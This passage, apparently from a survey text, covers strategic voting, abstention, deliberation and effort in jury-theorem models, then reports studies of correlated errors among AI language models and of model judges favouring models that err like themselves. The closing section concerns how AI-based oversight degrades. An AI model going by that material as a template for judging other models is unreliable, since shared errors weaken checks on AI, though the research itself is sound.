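$$\Pr(\text{acquit}\mid\text{guilty})\to1-\left(\frac{(1-t)(1-p)}{t\,p}\right)^{\frac{1-p}{2p-1}}$$

For *p* = 0.7 and *t* = 0.5, a very large jury convicts 22.7 percent of innocent defendants and acquits 47 percent of guilty ones. An innocent defendant receives about 1.5 votes to acquit on average and a guilty one about 0.6, however large the jury, so both errors remain common. The jury is wrong about 35 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a single juror.

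The following table compares error rates in equilibrium with those when jurors always follow their signals, for a jury of twelve with signals that are right 80 percent of the time and *t* = 0.9.

| Votes needed to convict | Innocent convicted, votes follow signals | Guilty acquitted, votes follow signals | Innocent convicted, equilibrium | Guilty acquitted, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.39% | 1.9% | 0.39% | 1.9% |
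| 8 | 0.06% | 7.3% | 0.11% | 6.7% |
| 12 | below 0.001% | 93.1% | 0.69% | 65.5% |

In equilibrium, a jury that needs all twelve votes to convict will convict the innocent and acquit the guilty more often than one that needs seven. At a quota of seven, jurors vote informatively but not sincerely. A guilty signal alone makes the probability of guilt 80 percent, which is below *t*, so a juror relying only on that signal would acquit. But if that juror's vote is pivotal, seven signals indicate guilt and five indicate innocence. The probability of guilt is then 94 percent, which is high enough to convict, so strategic reasoning leads the juror to vote in line with the signal.

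If one vote is enough to convict, this jury never convicts in equilibrium. When no one else votes to convict, every juror is pivotal but learns nothing from the others' votes, and a guilty signal alone is not enough to persuade a juror to convict. Jurors become less reluctant to vote for conviction as the quota rises, and the chance of convicting an innocent defendant is highest, at about 3 percent, when conviction requires three votes.

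Under any fixed quota short of unanimity, the chances of convicting an innocent defendant and of acquitting a guilty one both approach zero as the jury grows, because jurors can adjust their votes to suit the quota. Suppose a very large jury needs 90 percent of the votes to convict and signals are right 70 percent of the time. If jurors followed their signals, only about 70 percent would vote to convict a guilty defendant, and the jury would acquit almost everyone. In equilibrium, jurors whose signals point to innocence vote to convict about 79 percent of the time. About 94 percent of jurors then vote to convict a guilty defendant and about 85 percent vote to convict an innocent one, so the 90 percent quota falls between the two. Strategic voting can therefore make a large panel more accurate when the quota is too strict, but it cannot fully correct for a unanimity rule, because a single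 vote to acquit always decides the verdict.

In many real courts, unlike in this model, acquittal also needs a unanimous vote, and disagreement leads to a mistrial. Peter Coughlan showed that jurors may then have reason to follow their signals. A juror is pivotal whether the others all vote to convict or all vote to acquit, so being pivotal is no longer strong evidence of guilt. However, this system is slow. If signals are right 80 percent of the time and jurors do not confer, a jury of twelve agrees in only about one trial in fifteen, so a verdict takes about 175 jurors on average. A simple majority vote among 175 jurors would convict the innocent and acquit the guilty less often. Jurors also talk before they vote, which can remove much of the problem if they want the same things. The survey concludes that it is premature to propose reforms based on these models.

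### Why some equilibrium is at least as good as sincere voting

McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, showed that strategic voting need not undermine Condorcet's conclusions. Suppose all voters have the same goal, such as maximizing the probability of a correct decision. At least one combination of strategies achieves this goal best. Because the voters share the goal, none of them can do better by changing only their own strategy, so this combination is an equilibrium. It is also at least as accurate as sincere voting. Therefore, if sincere voting makes a panel more accurate than any one of its members, some equilibrium does too. If the accuracy of sincere voting approaches certainty as the panel grows, so does the accuracy of some sequence of equilibria.

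In the pandemic example, the best combination under majority rule is for one voter always to choose "low" and the other two to follow their signals. This is right 82.5 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for sincere voting. The argument doesn't guarantee that the voting rule is a good one. Suppose a jury must be unanimous to convict, each juror's signal is right 70 percent of the time, and the two kinds of error are equally bad. The jurors do best if one follows their own signal and the rest always vote to convict, which makes the jury right 70 percent of the time, however many jurors there are.

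McLennan's proof doesn't show which equilibrium the voters will play. The three people voting on restrictions could all vote "high" whatever they see. Nobody could change the result alone, so this is an equilibrium, but the group is right only half the time. In another equilibrium, each voter who gets a "high" signal randomly votes "low" about 2 percent of the time. The group is then right 81.05 percent of the time, barely more often than with sincere voting. To reach 82.5 percent, the voters have to agree on who will ignore their signal, and strangers voting by secret ballot have no obvious way to do so.

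Sincere voting can be an equilibrium and yet be far from the best one. The specialist and two general practitioners from the previous section are right 79.2 percent of the time if they all vote sincerely. Neither general practitioner can raise this figure by changing only their own way of voting. But if one always votes "cancer" and the other always votes "no cancer", their votes cancel out and the specialist decides, so the panel is right 90 percent of the time. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich construct a similar committee with one infallible member, in which two weaker members can make the committee infallible, but only if both change how they vote.

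They also prove that the quota with the highest attainable accuracy is the same whether members vote naively, choose the best combination of strategies, or are a mixture of both types. Someone setting a quota therefore doesn't need to know which kind of voters are on the panel. The result assumes that each member just favors one option or the other. It can fail if members have degrees of confidence and can choose how confident they must be to vote "yes".

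Allowing voters to change their strategies in groups can rule out bad equilibria. Han and colleagues study large electorates in which some people always want the same option and others want whichever option suits the state of the world. They consider equilibria in which no group can switch strategies together and appreciably benefit at least one member without harming another. In every such equilibrium, the probability that the electorate chooses what a fully informed majority would want approaches 1 as the electorate grows. Voters still have to find one of these equilibria. In another paper, Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues note that the known equilibria under majority rule are either randomized or asymmetric, and usually hard to compute.

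McLennan's argument also depends on voters having the same goal. Odora (2024), in *Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem*, studies elections in which everyone agrees on the better option in some states but not in others. He finds that the probability of a correct decision does not approach 1 in some circumstances, and that votes never reflect private information in large elections of this kind. Even a common goal may not be enough. Ellis, in *Condorcet Meets Ellsberg*, considers voters who all want the correct option but dislike unknown odds, and so judge each choice by the worst probabilities they consider possible. Under some conditions, such voters have no equilibrium that pools their information, and in at least one state the correct option wins no more than half the time.

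### Leaving the decision to better-informed voters

The two general practitioners could also abstain. If both did, the specialist would decide. If only one did, the other would sometimes tie with the specialist, and if a coin toss settled ties, the panel would be right only 75 percent of the time.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, showed that a poorly informed voter can do best by abstaining, even when voting costs nothing. They compare this to the winner's curse in auctions. The company with the most optimistic estimate of an oil lease's value tends to win the bidding, so a company that bids its full estimate will pay too much on average. It should choose its bid as if every other estimate were lower. A voter should likewise consider what must be true if their vote decides the election.

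In their example, an electorate chooses between the status quo and a new policy. Everybody prefers the new policy if its cost is low and the status quo if its cost is high, and the probability that it is high is 0.9. At least one voter knows the cost, but nobody knows how many do. Suppose the uninformed voters all choose the status quo, as seems natural. One of their votes can then be pivotal only if somebody has voted for the new policy, and only an informed voter who knew that the cost was low would have done that. Each uninformed voter would therefore do better to vote for the new policy. But if they all did, the new policy could win when its cost was high, and each would again want to switch.

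Uninformed voters can solve the problem by abstaining. If all the other uninformed voters abstain, one more uninformed vote can change the result only when there is exactly one informed voter and the vote opposes that person's. The uninformed voter therefore prefers to abstain, despite being 90 percent sure that the status quo is better.

The full model adds partisans, who support one side in any state. Just enough uninformed voters may then vote to offset the side with more partisans, while the rest abstain. In the model, large elections almost always produce the result a fully informed electorate would choose. The theory also explains why people who are already at the polls leave parts of the ballot blank. In Illinois in 1994, about 3.1 million people voted for governor but only 2.1 million voted on a proposed constitutional amendment, although the amendment came first on the ballot. The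 time and expense of getting to the polls can't explain this gap, but other things might, such as indifference to the amendment.

How well informed people are usually varies by degree. *Models in Political Economy* (Osborne, 2025) summarizes models in which people vote if the quality of their signal is above some threshold and abstain otherwise. *Aggregating Information by Voting* finds that moderately informed people keep voting even in large electorates, and that the resulting turnout pools information best. A campaign to make everyone vote, or to discourage the less informed from voting, could then reduce accuracy.

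In a secret ballot, where every vote counts equally, abstention can also take the place of weights. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich find that it helps most when some members deserve half the weight of others. A full-weight member who switches from "no" to "yes" changes the margin by two votes. A half-weight member can vote "yes" on a favorable signal and abstain on an unfavorable one, so that a change in the signal shifts the margin by only one. With a suitable threshold, the panel then decides as it would under the best weights.

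Under a unanimity rule, one option wins only if everybody votes for it. If each voter is either perfectly informed or not informed at all, the uninformed do not need to abstain. According to Osborne, they should all vote for that option, because any informed voter who knows it is wrong can still block it.

### Why people may vote sincerely after all

Austen-Smith and Banks's result depends on voters being certain how the others decide. In a large electorate where everyone has an informative signal, a near tie is extremely unlikely, but far more likely in one state than in the other. A pivotal voter therefore learns a great deal about the state. But a voter who is unsure how the others decide might instead attribute a near tie to many people having no evidence and voting more or less at random.

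Acharya and Meirowitz (2014), in *Sincere Voting in Large Elections*, built a model around this possibility. Suppose 1,001 people vote on the pandemic restrictions, and from one voter's point of view there is a one in a thousand chance that the other thousand all lack evidence and toss coins. If the others toss coins, the probability that they tie is about 2.5 percent. If they follow their signals, it is about 3 in 100 billion when the risk is low, and far lower still when the risk is high. So even though the coin-toss case is rare, a tie is more than 700,000 times as likely to come from coin tosses as from signals. Coin tosses reveal nothing about the virus, so a pivotal voter with a "high" signal should put the probability of high risk at 69 percent, as if deciding alone.

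The final version of *Sincere voting in large elections* (Acharya and Meirowitz, 2017) proves a result for elections in which some voters receive no evidence and nobody knows how likely each voter is to be one of them. The expected number of such voters can be arbitrarily small. If the electorate is large enough, everyone who does have evidence votes sincerely in every nondegenerate equilibrium in which voters of the same type behave alike. The result applies to large electorates, so it does not restore sincere voting in the panel of three.

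People may also value sincerity for its own sake. Many political scientists regard voting as expressive, meaning that people vote to state their beliefs rather than to change the result. Laslier and Weibull show that even a very weak dislike of voting against one's beliefs makes sincere voting an equilibrium in a large enough committee. In the pandemic example, if everyone else votes sincerely, a voter with a "high" signal who votes "low" raises the probability of a correct decision by 2.3 percentage points in a panel of three and 0.3 points in a panel of 101. In a panel of 1,001 the gain is about one in a hundred billion, which is too little for almost anyone to misreport an opinion.

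Publishing individual votes can also encourage sincere voting if the truth later comes out and members care about their reputation for judgment. Adding some randomness to the voting rule can do the same. If a ballot drawn at random decided the matter, each vote would be equally likely to count whatever the others did, so every member would have reason to vote sincerely. Laslier and Weibull prove that a slightly randomized majority rule makes sincere voting the only equilibrium, and that the rule's probability of error still approaches zero as the committee grows.

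These arguments are weakest for small panels, where one vote often decides the result. Acharya and Meirowitz note that many scholars doubt that citizens vote against their own information in large elections but find it plausible that members of juries and committees do.

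## Communication, effort and laboratory tests of strategic voting

In laboratory juries, many people do vote against their own evidence when a conviction must be unanimous. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) put volunteers into juries of three or six and gave each juror a private signal that was right 70 percent of the time. Some juries could convict by majority, while others had to be unanimous. In some trials, jurors also held a nonbinding straw poll before the real vote. Under unanimity, between 30 and 50 percent of the jurors whose signals pointed to innocence voted to convict.

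In the unanimity equilibrium, jurors whose signal points to innocence vote to convict 31 percent of the time in juries of three and 65 percent of the time in juries of six. Individual votes in the experiment roughly fit these predictions. The equilibrium also implies that a jury of six convicts 19 percent of innocent defendants under the unanimity rule, but only 7 percent under majority rule if a tie means acquittal. In the experiment, however, juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule.

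Guarnaschelli and colleagues explain both facts with a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people make random errors but make serious errors less often. Let Δ be the amount by which a vote to convict, rather than acquit, raises the probability of a correct verdict. In the model's usual form, the odds that a juror votes to convict are *e*<sup>λΔ</sup>, where λ measures how sensitive jurors are to Δ. Each juror's Δ depends on how the others vote, including their errors. For a jury of six, the table compares ordinary equilibrium with quantal response equilibrium when λ is 12.

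| Rule | Votes to convict on an innocent signal | Votes to convict on a guilty signal | Innocent convicted | Guilty acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, no errors | 65% | 100% | 19% | 48% |
| Unanimity, random errors | 55% | 93% | 9% | 71% |
| Majority, no errors | 0% | 100% | 7% | 26% |
| Majority, random errors | 26% | 85% | 23% | 30% |

Voting errors make wrongful convictions less likely under unanimity, because one stray vote to acquit frees the defendant, and more likely under majority rule, because a stray vote to convict can complete a majority. The ranking of the two rules therefore reverses, even though about half of the jurors with innocent signals still vote strategically under unanimity. The model has an advantage because its users can choose λ to fit the data.

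A rival explanation is that people differ in how many steps ahead they think. Çelebi and Penczynski (2023), in *Strategic Thinking in Jury Decisions*, also studied unanimous juries of three and six, and had subjects explain their votes in writing to a teammate. The simplest jurors in their model ignore their signals. Jurors who expect the others to do that follow their own signals, and jurors who expect the others to follow their signals always vote to convict. When signals are right two-thirds of the time, the best mixture of these last two types has 32 percent always voting to convict in a jury of three and 66 percent in a jury of six. But people found the larger jury harder to think about, and more of them followed their signals. This too leads to fewer convictions of the innocent and more acquittals of the guilty.

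People may vote against their evidence without having thought about being pivotal. In *Pivotal voting*, Davenport and Winet (2022) found that people who can tip a group's decision sometimes vote against their beliefs just to avoid indecision. The jurors' written explanations help distinguish those who reasoned strategically from those who only voted as if they had.

### Juries of twelve

In *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts* (2022), Anderson, Holt, Sieberg and Freeborn tested juries of twelve, the traditional size, with signals that were right 75 percent of the time. Each juror earned $4 for a correct verdict, $2 if the jury acquitted a guilty defendant and nothing if it convicted an innocent one. Conviction required either all twelve votes or ten of them. In some sessions the jurors all voted at once, and in others they voted in turn and saw the earlier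 votes.

| Votes needed and procedure | Votes to convict on an innocent signal | Votes to convict on a guilty signal | Innocent convicted | Guilty acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, equilibrium | 72% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| 12, all at once | 19% | 78% | 0 of 39 | 21 of 21 |
| 12, in turn | 56% | 97% | 4 of 48 | 35 of 52 |
| 10, equilibrium | 39% | 100% | 4% | 27% |
| 10, all at once | 15% | 80% | 0 of 28 | 30 of 32 |
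| 10, in turn | 35% | 93% | 7 of 46 | 18 of 54 |

(The article prints 73 percent as the predicted rate of acquitting the guilty when ten votes convict, but its predicted votes imply 27 percent. The other 73 percent are the convictions.)

When jurors in juries of twelve voted simultaneously, far fewer voted strategically than predicted in equilibrium, and the juries almost never convicted anybody. With votes this scattered, all twelve jurors would vote to convict a guilty defendant in only about one trial in 250. Strategic voting was therefore much weaker than in juries of three and six, although in theory it should be strongest in juries of twelve.

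Voting in turn changed behavior a great deal, although in theory the order of voting need not matter. Jurors could now see that a conviction was within reach, and they followed one another. Under the unanimity rule, jurors with an innocent signal faced earlier votes that gave reason to convict 105 times, and they voted to convict in 87 of those cases. One jury unanimously convicted an innocent defendant even though eight of its twelve signals pointed to innocence. Its first four jurors all had innocent signals but voted to convict, which misled any juror who took their votes as evidence of guilt.

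### Talking before the vote

In *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, Coughlan (2000) added two features of real trials to the unanimity model, the possibility of a mistrial and communication among jurors. He proved that with either one, sincere voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. A possible mistrial supports sincere voting because it makes a juror pivotal in more than one way, as the previous section described, while communication supports it because jurors no longer need to guess what the others know.

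Suppose twelve jurors each have a signal that is right 70 percent of the time, consider convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and need a unanimous vote to convict. If they can't communicate, the symmetric equilibrium convicts 21 percent of innocent defendants and acquits 48 percent of guilty ones. If they first hold a straw poll in which each reports their signal, everyone learns how many signals point to guilt and draws the same conclusion, so the real vote is unanimous. A jury that convicts on seven or more guilty signals then convicts 4 percent of the innocent and acquits 12 percent of the guilty. No juror gains by lying in the poll, because they all want the same verdict for any given set of true signals.

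People in experiments are fairly honest when they can communicate before voting. In the straw polls that Guarnaschelli and colleagues ran, jurors tended to reveal their signals, though not as fully as Coughlan's result predicts. In an experiment that Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv published in 2011, groups could talk freely before voting. *Consistency and Communication in Committees* (Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement, 2013) reports that members of these groups mostly told the truth and gave substantial weight to what others told them, even when their interests differed. Free discussion also largely removed the differences between voting rules.

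### When members want different things

In theory, honesty in a straw poll is fragile. Coughlan proved that full sharing followed by sincere voting is not an equilibrium if even one possible combination of signals would leave the members disagreeing after they had shared everything, however small the chance of such a disagreement.

Suppose three jurors decide by majority and their signals are right 80 percent of the time. Two are doves, who convict only if the probability of guilt exceeds 90 percent, which takes three guilty signals. The third is a hawk, who needs only 70 percent, which takes two. The doves control the verdict, so the hawk's report matters only if both of them have guilty signals. In that case, even if the hawk's own signal is innocent, two of the three signals point to guilt. That is enough for the hawk to want a conviction, so the hawk will claim to have a guilty signal.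 The doves can foresee this and will ignore the claim.

Deimen and colleagues show that richer evidence can restore the incentive to be honest, because a liar has to make up a story that fits evidence nobody has disclosed yet. In their model, a guilty signal also indicates how the crime happened, for instance in the morning or in the evening. The doves now convict only if all three signals indicate the same time of day, while the hawk would also convict if two indicate one time and the third the other. Suppose the hawk has an "evening" signal. Claiming "morning" would secure a conviction if both doves have "morning" signals, but it would prevent one if both have "evening" signals. The latter is more likely given the hawk's own signal, and it is also when the evidence of guilt is strongest. A hawk with an innocent signal has no reason to lie either, because even the hawk would not want to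 convict on two matching guilty signals and one innocent one.

David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen showed that uncertainty about each other's preferences can also lead jurors to share all their information and then vote sincerely, but not if the rule is unanimity. In their model of a three-member committee, discussion leads to more sharing and fewer errors under majority rule than under unanimity. Coughlan ranked the two rules the other way, and which ranking one accepts depends on whether one thinks jurors know each other's standards of proof.

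Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, asked more generally which outcomes a panel can reach if its members may communicate in any way they like. They found that the voting rule hardly matters, because in a panel of *n*, every quota from 2 to *n* − 1 allows exactly the same set of equilibrium outcomes.

If a panel can reach an outcome by talking and then voting under some quota, it can reach the same outcome under any quota between the two extremes. The members can settle the decision during the discussion and then all vote for it. One defector can't change a unanimous vote under these quotas, so nobody has a reason to defect. Whether members tell the truth in the discussion depends on how their reports affect the decision, and the quota doesn't change that. One round of public announcements is enough. A unanimity rule lets a single member block the option that needs every vote,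 so it allows only some of these outcomes. The same reasoning covers plurality rule and the Borda count when there are more than two options.

In one of Gerardi and Yariv's examples, two of four jurors want to convict if guilt is more than 40 percent likely, and the other two if it is more than 60 percent likely. If conviction requires two votes and the jurors cannot talk first, there is an equilibrium in which three jurors follow their signals and the fourth, one of the two with the stricter standard, always votes to acquit. The jury then convicts if at least two of the three signals point to guilt. If conviction requires three votes, the fourth juror would always have to vote to convict to produce the same verdicts, and would be unwilling to do so after a signal of innocence. If the jurors can talk before voting, they can reach these verdicts under either rule.

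Under this result, different voting rules allow the same set of possible outcomes, but panels using them may still reach different ones. The result also relies on people voting for a decision they may dislike because their own vote can't change it. Gerardi and Yariv describe a jury of twelve in which nine members are determined to acquit, three are determined to convict, and nobody has any private information. If each votes for the verdict they want, a quota of three or less means conviction and a higher one means acquittal, whatever they say beforehand. Gerardi and Yariv show that the equivalence still holds without such reluctant votes if some evidence could change every member's mind. Lawyers question prospective jurors partly to exclude those whose minds no evidence could change.

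### What discussion does to accuracy

Discussion affects two conditions of Condorcet's theorem. It spreads evidence, which makes each member more competent, but it also gives members something in common, which makes their errors more correlated. A secret ballot doesn't prevent this correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that deliberation makes individuals causally dependent even when their votes do not influence each other.

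In the simplest case, discussion makes each adviser more accurate, but the loss of independence exactly cancels the benefit to the panel. If three advisers have independent signals that are each right 70 percent of the time, a majority vote without discussion is right 78.4 percent of the time. If they first share their signals and each adopts the majority's view, each adviser is right 78.4 percent of the time, but they all make the same mistakes, so the panel is only as accurate as before. The person taking advice also loses the information in a split vote, because the advisers now always agree.

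Discussion is more accurate than an equal vote when it conveys how strong each person's evidence is, which the votes alone cannot do. The specialist and two general practitioners in the earlier example are right 79.2 percent of the time if they just vote, and 90 percent if the general practitioners learn enough from the conversation to defer to the specialist. Discussion is less accurate than voting if people adopt conclusions without learning the reasons for them. If three advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time all repeat the first speaker's answer, their accuracy falls to 70 percent, from the 78.4 percent they would reach by voting independently.

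Most discussions fall between these cases, where the size of the panel matters. Suppose talking raises each member's competence from 0.7 to 0.8 but leaves members with a latent correlation of 0.5 in the shared-factor model. The table gives majority accuracy before and after discussion, both for members whose errors were initially independent and for members who already had that correlation.

| State of the panel | 3 members | 9 members |
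|---|---|---|
| Before: competence 0.7, independent errors | 0.784 | 0.901 |
| Before: competence 0.7, latent correlation 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.754 |
| After: competence 0.8, latent correlation 0.5 | 0.839 | 0.865 |

If the members start out independent, this discussion makes a panel of three more accurate and a panel of nine less accurate, even though every member of both panels has improved. A large panel of independent voters already cancels most individual errors, so better members help it little and shared mistakes can hurt it a lot. Colleagues who trained together and read the same file are already far from independent before they talk. If discussion leaves the correlation between members unchanged, it helps panels of both sizes.

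The juries of twelve provide evidence of both effects, since seeing earlier votes is a crude form of communication. With innocent and guilty defendants weighted equally, voting in turn raised accuracy from 50 to 62 percent under unanimity and from 53 to 76 percent when ten votes were enough to convict. All eleven wrongful convictions in the experiment also occurred when jurors voted in turn. Part of the gain in accuracy came from coordination, because jurors who vote at once under a strict quota can hardly ever convict. A jury that had pooled all twelve signals would have been right about 97 percent of the time. The verdicts still left out most of the jurors' evidence, because a vote conveys less information than a report of the signal, and almost none if it copies an earlier vote.

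A panel can keep some of the benefits of both independent judgment and discussion by having members record their judgments before anyone speaks and vote again afterwards. The person taking advice then has the votes that the discussion did not influence as well as the better-informed later ones.

### When checking takes effort

Condorcet's theorem takes voters' competence as given, but real advisers often have to do work to become competent, such as reading the file or testing the code. They have less reason to do this work on a larger panel, because it takes the same effort but is less likely to change the decision.

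Suppose panel members who check a case each get a signal that is right 70 percent of the time, and those who don't check get no signal. The panel follows the majority of the signals and tosses a coin if they are tied. Each member thinks checking is worth the effort only if it raises the panel's accuracy by more than three percentage points. If everybody else checks, one more check helps only when the other signals are tied, in which case it raises accuracy from 50 to 70 percent.

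| Panel size | Chance that the others' signals are tied | Gain from one more check, in percentage points | Worth the cost of 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 8.4 | Yes |
| 5 | 26% | 5.3 | Yes |
| 7 | 19% | 3.7 | Yes |
| 9 | 14% | 2.7 | No |
| 11 | 10% | 2.1 | No |

In a panel of seven, it is an equilibrium for everyone to check, and the panel is right 87.4 percent of the time. If four equally able and honest members join, it is no longer an equilibrium for everyone to check. If all eleven behave alike, each checks with a probability of about 39 percent in equilibrium. On average just over four people check, though sometimes only one or two do, and the panel's accuracy falls to 79.7 percent. A very large panel would be right about 79 percent of the time.

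Koriyama and Szentes (2009) report in *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that Kaushik Mukhopadhaya used numerical examples in 2003 to show that large committees whose members decide at random whether to gather information can do worse than small ones whose members all gather it.

Each member weighs only their own benefit from a better decision, not the benefit to everyone else it affects, so panels gather too little information. In the example, the panel of eleven could recover its accuracy by naming seven members to check. Each of the seven would then have reason to do the work, and the other four would have no reason to check as well.

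A strict quota can weaken the incentive further. Koriyama and Szentes also cite a 2004 result by Nicola Persico that a rule requiring strong consensus is best only if signals are accurate enough. Under unanimity, a vote to convict matters only if everyone else votes to convict too. If the defendant is guilty and all seven jurors follow their signals, the other six all vote to convict 53 percent of the time when signals are 90 percent accurate, but only 12 percent of the time when they are 70 percent accurate.

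Koriyama and Szentes themselves reach a more reassuring conclusion about oversized committees. They define the optimal committee as the smallest one that can achieve the greatest total benefit, net of the cost of gathering information. They prove that any larger committee, even in its worst equilibrium, does better than a committee with two members fewer than the optimum. In their example, 100 people share the benefits of the decision and the optimal committee has twelve members. A committee of all 100 would still do better than a committee of ten, and the combined signals of ten members are right 99.9 percent of the time.

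The proof requires that members want the same thing, that they pool their signals perfectly, and that each signal has a fixed cost. The gain from each additional signal must also shrink quickly at first and then more slowly, so that the ratio of each gain to the one before rises as signals accumulate. Signals that vary in strength along a bell curve can meet this condition, but yes/no signals never do, because a second signal of equal strength can at most create a tie. In the example above, where this condition fails, the best size is seven, but the panel of eleven is less accurate than a panel of five, which is right 83.7 percent of the time.

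The minimum effort needed to learn anything also matters. César Martinelli showed in 2006 that if members can learn a little with almost no effort, a committee's probability of deciding correctly can approach 1 as it grows, even though each member does less and less. Koriyama and Szentes reply that jurors have to sit through the trial whether or not they pay attention. The free-riding example is the closer model for a panel whose members give only yes/no verdicts and must each read a long file before they know anything. Adding reviewers to such a panel can reduce the number who read the file.

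## How independent the errors of AI models and people are in practice

How much a panel of AI models gains by voting depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. Researchers measure this by giving many models the same questions and comparing their answers with an answer key. They consistently find that models share far more mistakes than they would if their errors were independent. They disagree about whether voting still helps, partly because they compare panels with different baselines.

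### Measuring shared errors

Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and 10 of these are the same questions. Independent errors would coincide on only about four. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two error rates and *r* is the error correlation, the share of questions that both models get wrong is

$$e_1e_2+r\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

Here that gives 0.04 + 0.16*r* = 0.10, so the error correlation is 0.375. The latent correlation for the same pair is about 0.6.

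Some researchers instead look only at the questions both models got wrong and measure how often the models chose the same wrong answer. This rate is always 100 percent on yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer, so the measure is useful only for questions with at least three options. With four options, two models that picked at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

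Shared difficulty affects all these measures. Suppose every model is right 95 percent of the time on half of the questions and 55 percent of the time on the other half, and their errors are otherwise independent. Their error correlation is then 0.21, even though the models share only the difficulty of the questions. This correlation does not limit how accurate a large panel can become, because each model is more likely to be right than wrong on every question. Shared difficulty raises the latent correlation in the same way.

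How often models agree when they are wrong depends on how tempting each wrong answer is. If one of three wrong options attracts 80 percent of mistaken answers and the others 10 percent each, two unrelated models that both err will choose the same wrong option 66 percent of the time. A high rate of agreement may mean that the models share a flaw or that the question has a wrong answer that would mislead people too. Both causes have the same effect on a panel voting on that question, but replacing some of the models can help only if they share a flaw.

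### More accurate models make more similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 13 percent expected from random choice. On the second, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. Nearly every pair agreed more often than expected by chance.

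On the second leaderboard, having the same developer raised the agreement rate by only about two percentage points. Accuracy made a larger difference. The researchers' regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different developers would give the same wrong answer on about 60 percent of the questions both miss, rising to about 74 percent if each model were one standard deviation more accurate. Part of this increase could come from the questions, since those that strong models still miss may have the most tempting wrong answers.

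Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. Weaker models scored too high because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. Stronger models scored too low because some of their correct answers were marked wrong on questions the grading model had missed.

In a simulated job market, 20 companies each interviewed the quarter of applicants they ranked highest. If the companies had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interviews. When each company used a randomly chosen model to rank them, about 20 percent received none. Some of this overlap is desirable, since good judges should agree about who is unsuitable for a job.

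Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for accuracy more directly. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions, so agreement at that level is no sign of similarity. Their measure takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most there could be:

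$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

It counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only the model's first choice.

The study used this measure to compare 130 models in five groups of similar accuracy, pairing only models from different developers. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. They were only slightly more alike on harder questions than on easier ones, which suggests that question difficulty is not the main reason for this pattern.

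Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge, without an answer key, the written answers of 39 models to questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult general test. Every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the small Qwen model scored lower on the multiple-choice version, with 41 percent to the Llama model's 51. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

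Better models can share a larger part of their errors and still both be wrong on the same question less often. If two models are each wrong on 40 percent of questions, with an error correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 23 percent. If two stronger models are each wrong on 10 percent, with a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 6 percent. But when one of the stronger models is wrong, the other is also wrong 64 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the weaker pair, so a second opinion catches a smaller share of the stronger models' mistakes.

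### Nine models with about two votes

Neither study measured the accuracy of a panel, but Kohli (2026) did in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The panel consisted of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

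The average correlation between the nine models' errors was 0.39, which makes their votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best model and 67.5 percent for the average model. In a simulation that kept each model's error pattern but made the errors independent, the majority was right about 94 percent of the time.

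All nine models were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such joint failure would be expected. The models all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was right 90.9 percent of the time.

Kohli's simulation adjusted for difficulty by sorting the pairs into three groups based on how much the human labelers disagreed. This adjustment accounted for only 7 percent of the gap between 72 and 94 percent, or 13.5 percent with ten groups. But sentences that people find easy may still be hard for models, so the adjustment probably misses some of the difficulty that the models share.

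The best member also beat the panel on two more sentence tests and on a test of choosing the better of two chatbot answers, by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their error correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 percent. Weighting votes by each model's accuracy brought the panel's accuracy only to 72.2 percent. A method that estimates each model's reliability from its agreement with the others, without an answer key, did slightly worse than an ordinary vote. Agreement is a poor measure of reliability when some of the models make the same mistakes.

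### Choosing a quota for models that err together

Li and Hai tested 28 models on approve-or-reject decisions. The models judged whether evidence supported a claim, whether a mathematical solution was correct, whether a program worked, and whether an answer was true or a popular misconception. Each model judged all 1,557 items four times, for a total of 174,384 votes.

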